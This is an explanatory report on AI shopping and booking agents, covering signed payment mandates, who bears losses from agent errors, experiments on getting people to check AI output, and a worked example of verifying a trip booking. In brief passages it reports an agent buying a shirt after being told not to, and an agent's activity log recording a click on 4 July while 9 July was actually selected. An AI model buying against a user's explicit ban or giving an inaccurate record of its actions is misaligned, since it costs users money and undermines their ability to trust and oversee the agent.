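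The alternative is to set limits in advance. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects Wallet users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* already restricts a payment token to a maximum amount and an expiry date. If an agent misreads a $300 price as $30, a $50 cap on the token blocks the payment. American Express is developing a system that compares each purchase with the customer's preferences and limits before payment, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026).

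Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds a signed record of what the user allowed. The user's device signs the record with a secret key, and other companies can confirm the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the record afterwards, even by one character, the signature no longer matches.

In the design that Google announced in September 2025, these records are called mandates. A purchase made while the user is away works like this:

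1. The user describes the purchase, and the agent turns the request into an *intent mandate* with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.
2. The user reviews and signs the intent mandate.
3. The agent searches. When it finds something that meets the conditions, it produces a *cart mandate* with the exact items and price.
4. A *payment mandate* informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

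If the user is present, they sign the cart mandate after seeing the items and price, much as with the Wallet.

The shop can verify the signature and check the order against any condition it can test, such as the total or the date. The bank can see that the payment came through an agent with signed authority. In a dispute, AP2's records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received (Luitel, 2026, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*).

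Accurate records can still leave a dispute unresolved if nothing links them. Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the shop has the order and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that appears in every company's records, and having the shop check the signed limits at checkout. A ban on buying would then stop the order even if the agent had access to the account.

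Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. It also can't show that the user read the mandate before signing it. If the agent misread the request while writing the conditions, the signature makes the mistake look like the user's choice. Luitel wants the provider to keep the original request so that investigators can compare it with the signed conditions.

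### A price cap and the wrong cartridge

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to buy a PX-40 ink cartridge for no more than $45. The agent writes a mandate that allows one purchase of printer ink, by Friday, for up to $45 including delivery, but it leaves out the model number. The user signs the mandate, and the agent finds two cartridges.

| Signed condition | PX-40, $47 delivered | PX-45, $40 delivered |
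|---|---|---|
| Printer ink | Meets it | Meets it |
| Arrives by Friday | Meets it | Meets it |
| No more than $45 | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Fits the user's printer (not in the mandate) | Yes | No |

The agent buys the PX-45, which is the wrong cartridge, because the right one costs more than the cap allows. The signature is valid, the order meets every condition, and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. A price cap prevents expensive mistakes, but a wrong item often costs less than the right one and so falls within the cap.

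The cap is still useful because it limits the loss to $45 per purchase, whatever the agent buys. In the rule for when a check is worthwhile, it limits *L* without lowering the chance of an error. Under a mandate that allowed one order a week, a user could still lose $180 in four weeks before opening a box.

Adding the model number to the mandate would exclude the PX-45. Neither cartridge would then qualify, and the agent would have to ask whether the user would pay $2 more, which is a prompt worth reading. Wagman suggests that mandates should include conditions for going back to the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me."

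This problem gets worse as the budget grows. Wagman imagines a family that gives an agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, all within the budget. A holiday has to meet many more conditions than an ink cartridge does, and the user may not think of most of them until the agent breaks one.

### Who pays for the mistake

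Under current US rules, the user would probably bear the loss on the cartridge unless the shop accepts a return. Federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who told an agent to buy ink has authorised it to do so. Under the debit card rules, payments by someone to whom the customer gave the card similarly don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. Both sets of rules were written with people in mind, so how they apply to software is open to dispute.

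Credit card holders can also dispute goods that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, while the federal debit rules focus on errors in the payment itself. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Neither set of rules helps much here, because the payment was correct and the shop sent what the agent ordered. In Luitel's shirt example, the user has a better argument because the instruction ruled out any purchase, but the bank may see only a valid order from the user's own account.

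In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, the head of the identity company Nametag, says that banks hold users responsible for purchases once they have authorised the AI to act. The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. Painter also recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. The balance caps spending without any new protocol, but users who pay from the account by debit card have fewer dispute rights than they would with a credit card.

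Under their terms, the companies refer most complaints to someone else. OpenAI leaves delivery and returns to the shop, and buyers keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. Link, a payment service with its own wallet for agents, takes complaints about duplicate charges itself, but refers users to the shop if it shipped the wrong item and to the agent's platform if the agent chose the wrong product. The cartridge buyer would therefore contact the agent's platform, but Link's guidance doesn't promise that the platform will refund anything.

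According to Wagman, no rule yet determines who should bear the loss when an agent spends within its limits but against the user's wishes. Those responsible could include the user who gave an ambiguous instruction, the provider whose model misread it, and the platform that ranked the options. Wagman suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, and compares this to chip cards, where whichever party hadn't adopted the technology became liable for certain counterfeit fraud. In the cartridge example, that might be the provider, whose software could have copied the model number into the mandate at almost no cost. At the panel covered by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

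Congress hasn't settled the question. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions for users. Luitel notes that it would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. AP2 also doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

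Some companies are blocking purchases by agents for now. JPMorgan Chase stops agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers share their card details with them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

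## Accuracy marks, warnings and forced pauses: experiments on getting readers to check

A spending cap limits the cost of a mistake, but somebody still has to notice the wrong ink cartridge. Researchers have tested several ways of getting people to check AI output more often or more carefully. A good method does this without making people reject more correct outputs.

### Marks that show how sure the AI is

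An accuracy mark is a sign beside an answer that suggests how reliable it is, such as "high confidence", "85%" or a row of source icons. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) call these marks factuality indicators in *When Should I Trust This?*, for which they surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

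The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. The screenshot had either no mark or one of five kinds. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and then learned whether it was correct.

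Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average. Among people who saw a confidence mark, answers marked "high" averaged 3.77 and those marked "low" 3.62, so the mark affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The researchers found no sign that the mark's effect differed between right and wrong answers, so a mistaken "high" mark could make a dangerous dose look safer.

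Once participants learned the truth, their trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on average if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had been marked "high". Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers mark answers conservatively, but a "low" mark on a correct answer may lead people to waste time checking it or to reject it.

People also disagree about what a confidence mark means. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

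A mark can help people decide where to check, but only if it is accurate enough. In the earlier example of a $50 errand, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5%. Suppose the agent gets 10% of these errands wrong. The table shows two hypothetical marks, each of which wrongly labels 10% of correct results "low".

| | Mark that flags 70% of wrong results | Mark that flags 30% of wrong results |
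|---|---|---|
| Error rate among results marked "low" | 44% | 25% |
| Error rate among results marked "high" | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Should the user check results marked "high"? | No | Yes |

The better mark lets the user limit checking to the 16% of results marked "low". Users should still check every result if they have the worse mark, but the word "high" gives them a reason to skip some.

Warren and colleagues measured opinions of screenshots, so their experiment doesn't show how many errors people would catch or how many correct answers they would reject. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured decisions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two photos of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and then answered again. Correct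 answers earned a bonus.

For one group, the researchers highlighted the words in the advice that the model had generated with low confidence. This made people less likely to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad. Of the three aids in the experiment, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice. It is also easy to misread, because the model's confidence can be low when several wordings would fit, even if the fact is right.

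### Warnings

The simplest aid is a line of text under every answer. Kelley and colleagues tested the wording of such notices in a survey for Google and the Ad Council, letting people highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful. People found advice to check results or send feedback more helpful than general warnings that AI makes mistakes, perhaps because most already knew that it does.

Bo and colleagues also tested a disclaimer, which they describe as a fixed notice of the kind that encourages users to verify answers. It reduced reliance on bad advice. It was also the only one of the three aids to improve appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad), but only on the logic questions.

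The results may differ between the two tasks because people could check their answers in only one of them. A logic question contains everything needed to test an answer, so a person who takes the notice seriously can reread the argument. Nobody can verify the number of beans in a photo when most are out of sight. If this explanation is right, a notice would help more when the evidence is on the same screen.

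The disclaimer might have less effect in everyday use. Participants had worked out their own answer before they saw the advice, while someone who asks an agent to find a flight usually has no answer to compare. Participants also saw only four pieces of advice, and people could stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer. Anthropic's testers similarly refused fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of prompts.

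### Making people stop and think

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves think again before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They call such measures *cognitive forcing functions* because people have to think before they can continue.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to do one of three things to see the suggestion: give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The three obstacles had similar effects.

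When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion right away accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who faced an obstacle. The table shows how often each group chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is an estimate based on the published averages and the AI's accuracy.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
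| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pause more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people did even better if they never saw its bad suggestion. Across all questions, the pause made no detectable difference, apparently because people gained an estimated 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions that the AI got wrong but lost about 5 on the other three quarters, where some must have rejected good advice.

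Whether a pause improves accuracy would then depend on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is its error rate, the gain is 19 × *e* points and the loss is 5 × (1 − *e*) points. The two are equal when *e* is about 21%. With a more accurate AI, the pause would lead to more wrong decisions overall. This threshold is very rough, because the 5-point loss is small enough to be due to chance. It also assumes that all wrong decisions are equally bad. A traveller who rejects a good hotel may lose ten minutes, while one who accepts a booking for the wrong month could lose the price of the room.

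Participants rated the systems with a pause as more complex than the others (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the designs, people were best at overcoming the AI's errors with the systems they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction might drop the version that best helps people catch mistakes.

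Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people in the top half on this trait got the whole task right (both the removal and the best replacement) 11% of the time with a pause and 2% without. In the bottom half, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts at the easier step of picking the ingredient to remove. Although the top half gained more on the whole task, their rating for wanting to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44 with the pause, while the bottom half's rating did not fall.

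### Forced pauses with language models

Bo and colleagues had every participant answer before seeing the advice, including those who received no other aid, so their results show what an aid adds to a forced pause. One group received hints without a stated answer and had to work out what the advice implied. On both tasks, these participants were better at sticking with their own answer when they should have, but they took significantly longer.

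Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with a plan and draft by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

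People who identified an assumption accepted the fewest flawed drafts and rejected the fewest good ones, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, which accepted the most flawed drafts. Neither question was reliably better than clicking "Proceed". Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people who identified an assumption were instead less accurate than the control group. This analysis also makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without, although participants did worse on them. A likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, this analysis would also favour the assumptions question, but as published the two conflict.

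The control group also had reasons to look closely at the draft, because all participants had to rate how ready it was before the question appeared and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. A user at home would have neither reason, so a question about assumptions could make more difference, or the user might click through it.

### Explanations that make checking easier

A forced pause adds effort even when the AI's answer is correct. The opposite approach is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh effort against reward when choosing whether to do a task themselves, verify the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes verifying the answer much easier than doing the task.

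They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. People's overall accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more answers, as people tended to do with the aids that Bo and colleagues tested.

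The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid 50 cents rather than one cent.

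These results fit the rule for when checking is worthwhile. A clearer explanation lowers *c*, the cost of checking, and a larger bonus raises *L*, the loss from a mistake. If a better explanation cut the cost of checking a $50 errand from $2 to 50 cents, the break-even error rate would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and checking would remain worthwhile even with a much more accurate agent.

The theory also helps explain why explanations failed in other studies. In the meal experiment, the AI erred by overlooking the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation described how well each suggested replacement would work, so people had to examine the plate themselves to find the error, which was most of the original task. The list of requirements and assumptions in the Magentic-UI studies had a similar problem, since checking with it took longer than people expected the tasks to take by hand.

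But an explanation can be easy to check and still fail to expose the error. The highlighted routes worked because a wrong answer always crossed a wall. The redesigned Magentic-UI trace raised people's confidence in answers they wrongly accepted without helping them catch more errors. An agent that misreads a date can give a clear explanation that contains the wrong date. In the rule's terms, that explanation lowers *c* but leaves *q*, the chance of catching a mistake, close to zero. Showing the date on the hotel's confirmation beside the date the user asked for would be more useful, because the user could spot a wrong month in seconds.

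Effort and reward don't fully explain whether readers check. Yazan and colleagues found that checking was mostly a personal habit, so making a check easier may do little for someone who never thinks to check.

### Judging news after the AI has gone

Help with checking could also make people worse at checking on their own. To look for this effect, Rani, Danry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 67 online participants from the US and UK for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025). In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

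The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But on the new items that followed, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all the decline was on fake items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

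The 15-point drop is between the ends of two sessions, after participants had used the chatbot in both. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes it as a decline from before the study started. A lasting loss of skill should also appear at the start of the later sessions. The results fit a temporary effect better, such as tiredness near the end of a 40-minute session or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's opinion.

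The study also had no group that judged the news without AI for four weeks, so some or all of the decline could have happened anyway. For example, paid participants may have put in less effort by the third session. The results contain no evidence that the chatbot made people better at judging news on their own, and only weak evidence that it made them worse. About a quarter of participants still came to believe that it had taught them to spot false news.

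The study also does not show what happens when the AI is wrong. Rani and colleagues removed the news items their system had misjudged, so deferring to the chatbot was usually a good strategy. In everyday use, someone who defers this way would also accept its mistakes.

The way the chatbot helped may have mattered. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation, though this difference could be due to chance, and better on new ones afterwards. Valdemar Danry, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News that chatbots that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance than those that "ask". However, the researchers didn't assign the questions at random. Guiding questions were linked even more strongly to how well people did before they used the chatbot in each session, so the chatbot may have asked more of them of people who were already good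 at spotting fakes.

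## Checking one trip booking: what to verify, when and against what

A user who is willing to check an AI agent's work still has to decide where to start. Suppose a user in Denver asks an agent to book a flight and hotel for a conference in Washington, DC, and to list 60 restaurants near the venue. The dates, prices and error rates in this example are illustrative.

The conference runs from 14 to 16 April 2027. The organiser postponed it by a week, but the agent takes its dates from an events directory that still lists 7 to 9 April. It finds a return flight for $400 and a nonrefundable hotel room for $600, both for the wrong week.

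### What depends on what

The six facts to check in the booking are the dates, the city and airport, the traveller's name, the currency, the total price and the refund terms. The US Department of Transportation's *Fly Rights*, an archived guide that may be partly out of date, recommends reviewing several of these before clicking "Submit". It also advises travellers to check which airport they are using in cities with more than one. Washington, for example, has Reagan National and Dulles, and Baltimore's airport is close enough for a browsing agent to choose it.

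In the lines below, an arrow means that a mistake on the left also spoils whatever is on the right.

- Conference dates → flight dates → fare → total price
- Conference dates → hotel nights → room price → total price
- Venue → city and airport → fare → total price
- Venue → choice of hotel, restaurant list
- Currency → price comparison → choice of flight and hotel
- Traveller's name → ticket
- Chosen fare and room rate → refund terms

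Getting the conference dates wrong makes the flight, the hotel and the price comparison all wrong, while a misspelled name affects only the ticket. Comparing one part of the booking with another would not reveal the wrong dates, because the hotel nights match the flights and the total is correct for that week.

Changing the dates on the chosen flight would not fully fix the booking, because the agent compared prices for the wrong week. Suppose it picked airline A because A charged $400 for that week and airline B charged $430. For the right week, A charges $510 and B charges $440. A user who only changes the dates on A's flight pays $70 too much.

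### Which checks come first

Under the rule for when a check is worth doing, a check avoids an expected loss of *q* × *p* × *L*. The checks can be ranked by dividing this loss by the minutes each one takes. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Fact to check | Chance it is wrong (*p*) | Loss if wrong (*L*) | Chance of catching it (*q*) | Minutes | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
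| Conference dates | 4% | $1,000 | 95% | 1 | $38.00 |
| Traveller's name | 1% | $400 | 95% | 0.5 | $7.60 |
| Currency and total price | 5% | $160 | 90% | 1 | $7.20 |
| City and airport | 2% | $300 | 90% | 1 | $5.40 |
| Refund terms | 10% | $150 | 80% | 3 | $4.00 |

The dates come first because the loss from a wrong date includes everything that depends on it. Counting only the flight would put the loss at $400 and the value of the check at $15.20 a minute. The refund terms are the most likely to be wrong, but they matter only if the user has to cancel. At the table's assumed 25% chance of cancellation, the average loss from wrong terms on a $600 room is $150.

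If the user values a minute at 40 cents, all five checks are worth making. Together they take six and a half minutes, or $2.60 of the user's time, and avoid an expected loss of about $66. The first minute of checking avoids more than half of that loss. The date check would still rank first unless the chance of a wrong date fell below 0.8%.

### When to make each check

The most valuable check may only become possible later in the booking. The hotel's final price, for example, may not appear until the checkout page.

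| When | What to check | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Dates, city, name and limits in the request, and what the agent plans to assume | Organiser's page, photo ID |
| Before the agent compares prices | Dates, venue and airport it is using | Organiser's page, a map |
| Just before payment | All six facts on the checkout page | The request, and the seller's own terms |
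| Soon after payment | The confirmed booking | The airline's and hotel's own records |

Before the run, the user can copy the dates from the organiser's page into the request, so the agent doesn't need the directory. The user can also settle choices that would otherwise become hidden assumptions, like those in the Magentic-UI studies. For instance, a user who wants a hotel within walking distance should say how far they are willing to walk.

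In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) found that an unclear request makes errors hard to recognise later. In two of the eight hotel bookings in their preliminary study, participants missed an error, partly because it was unclear what counted as an error. The agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would prefer.

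Their main experiment supports checking early. In it, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game. Six of each person's seven runs contained a mistake to find and correct. In three of those, the person checked only at the end. In the other three, the agent also paused for checks during the run, at points a model had chosen to minimise the expected total time.

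The extra checks cut the average time to a correct result by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The time fell by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came midway, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

The difference arises because the agent has to redo every step from the mistake onward. If a run has *n* steps and the mistake is in step *m*, a user who finds it only at the end has to wait while the agent repeats *n* − *m* + 1 steps. The shopping task had eight steps of 20 seconds each, so a mistake in the first step meant repeating 160 seconds of work, and one in the last step meant repeating 20.

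Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, though agents often failed at those. The experiment also measured only time, and nobody could lose money. On a real booking, the check before payment is worth making even if it adds a few seconds, because the user may not be able to undo a mistake after paying.

The dates need checking again at that point, because an agent can have the right date and still select the wrong one. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

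The total also needs checking on the checkout page. The Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising* (2026) explains that US rules require advertised air fares to include all taxes but allow advertised hotel prices to leave out government charges. If $80 of the $600 hotel bill is tax, an agent that adds the two advertised prices will report $920 instead of $1,000.

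Air fares could also become easier to misread. The same document proposes letting airlines display the pre-tax fare as prominently as the total. *Trump administration weighs airfare rule changes* (Cudahy, 2026) gives the example of a $75 fare listed with $30 in taxes and fees and a $105 total. An agent could mistake the $75 for the full price.

### Twenty-four hours to undo a flight

For some purchases, the user has a short time to undo a mistake. According to the Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, for tickets bought at least seven days before departure, US rules require airlines either to let the passenger cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or to hold the reservation at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment.

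An airline doesn't have to offer both, so the user should find out which one applies before paying. It also doesn't have to change a date or correct a misspelled name for free. Cancelling and booking again may be cheaper than paying a change fee, though the fare may have risen.

If the airline offers refunds, a user who notices on the evening of booking that the flight is for the wrong week can recover the $400. Two days later, the whole fare may be lost. A card alert wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the charge matches what the user expected.

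The rule doesn't apply to tickets bought through online travel agencies or other third parties, so it matters where the agent buys the ticket. The department's page doesn't mention AI agents, but a ticket that an agent buys on the airline's own site, in the user's account, would presumably count as a purchase from the airline.

United blocks AI agents from booking flights, so its passengers have to buy their tickets themselves. The airline believes agents pose security risks and may violate federal rules, according to Campbell (2026) in *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. An agent can still help with the search if the airline allows it, and the user then sees the checkout page before paying.

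The 24-hour rule covers only the flight. If the hotel room is nonrefundable, the user could buy the flight first, check the airline's confirmation against the organiser's page, and pay for the room later that day. The room might sell out in those few hours, but if the date was wrong, the user would have to do little more than rebook the flight.

### Leaving the page the agent used

The user needs a source that the agent did not rely on, preferably from the organisation responsible for the information. The directory that the agent used would only confirm the wrong dates. The user can check the dates against the organiser's current page or registration email, and the flight against the airline's own record under the booking reference.

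This resembles *lateral reading*, in which professional fact checkers leave an unfamiliar page and open new tabs to see what others say about it. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts this with checklists that encourage close reading of the original page. Reading the directory more closely would not reveal that it lists the conference in the wrong week.

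In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022), Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues tested whether a brief tip could get people to read laterally. In the second of two experiments, 3,003 UK residents each judged whether a Facebook-style post about science was valid. Most didn't know the post's source, and all were free to leave the page and search.

Some participants first saw a pop-up that recommended lateral reading and looking beyond the first search results. The researchers promised others double pay for a correct answer, and another group got both the pop-up and the promise.

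| Group | Correct judgements | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Double pay | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Both | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The pop-up's gain of 1.6 percentage points could have been due to chance. The pop-up slightly improved a finer score that also counted how definite people's ratings were. It led more people to use the recommended techniques than the money did, but the money improved accuracy more. Knowing how to check seems to help less when people have little reason to make the effort.

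People are also less likely to look elsewhere when they trust the source. In the first experiment, 6.7% of those who saw the pop-up used the techniques on posts from trusted sources, compared with 20% on posts from unknown ones. A user who trusts the agent may likewise skip the organiser's page.

The conference dates should be easier to check than the posts, because the traveller already knows that the organiser sets them, whereas participants had to work out which websites to believe about an unfamiliar scientific claim.

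### Sampling the restaurant list

Checking 60 restaurants at a minute each would take an hour, so the user might check a random sample instead. If a share *e* of the entries is wrong and the user checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong entry is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ

If 5% of entries are wrong, checking ten of them will find at least one error about 40% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, you would need to check 59 entries, which is nearly the whole list.

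The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the user could pick the same restaurant twice, so it is only approximate for a short list. If exactly three of the 60 entries are wrong and the user never repeats one, ten checks have a 43% chance of finding an error. A 95% chance takes 38 checks, which is still well over half the list. Both calculations assume that the user recognises every error they see.

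*AI can plan your dream event* (Konsel-Taylor, 2026) cites a survey by the company Greetwell in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations said they had been directed to a place or activity that didn't exist. This is a share of travellers, not of recommendations. If each traveller had followed up, say, 20 recommendations, the formula shows that an error rate of about 0.9% per recommendation would produce that result.

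The user also has to decide what counts as a wrong entry. *WideSearch* (2025), a test of agents that compile tables from the web, scores single cells and whole rows separately, and counts a task as successful only if the entire table is right. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), which tested 20 web agents on Korean tables, reports an example in which the score was 92.8 out of 100 for finding the right items but 53.7 for getting whole rows right.

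Suppose each row in a list of restaurants has five details, such as address and opening hours, and each detail has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 23% of the rows would contain a mistake. Someone who checked every detail in ten rows would have a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 40% for someone who checked only one detail in each.

Sampling is enough when the user wants to know whether the list is broadly usable and a single wrong entry would do little harm. One or two checks would probably reveal a widespread problem, such as the agent measuring every distance from the wrong venue. But ten correct entries in a row are weak evidence that the list is nearly perfect, because this would happen 60% of the time even if 5% of the entries were wrong.

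When one wrong entry could be serious, such as a restaurant wrongly listed as safe for someone with a nut allergy, the user has to check every entry that somebody might rely on, not just a sample. A sample also can't reveal restaurants that the agent left out. To find those, the user has to take places from another source, such as a map of the area, and look for them in the list.

For an ordinary dinner, the user can wait to check a restaurant's entry until they have chosen to go there. Suppose 5% of entries are wrong, a wasted trip to a closed restaurant costs $20, a one-minute check catches 80% of the errors, and the user's time is worth 40 cents a minute. Checking a restaurant the user is about to visit avoids an expected loss of 80 cents, twice the value of the time it takes. If the user will visit only four of the 60 restaurants on the list, checking a random entry avoids an expected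 loss of only about 5 cents, so it makes more sense to check those four than to spend an hour on the whole list.
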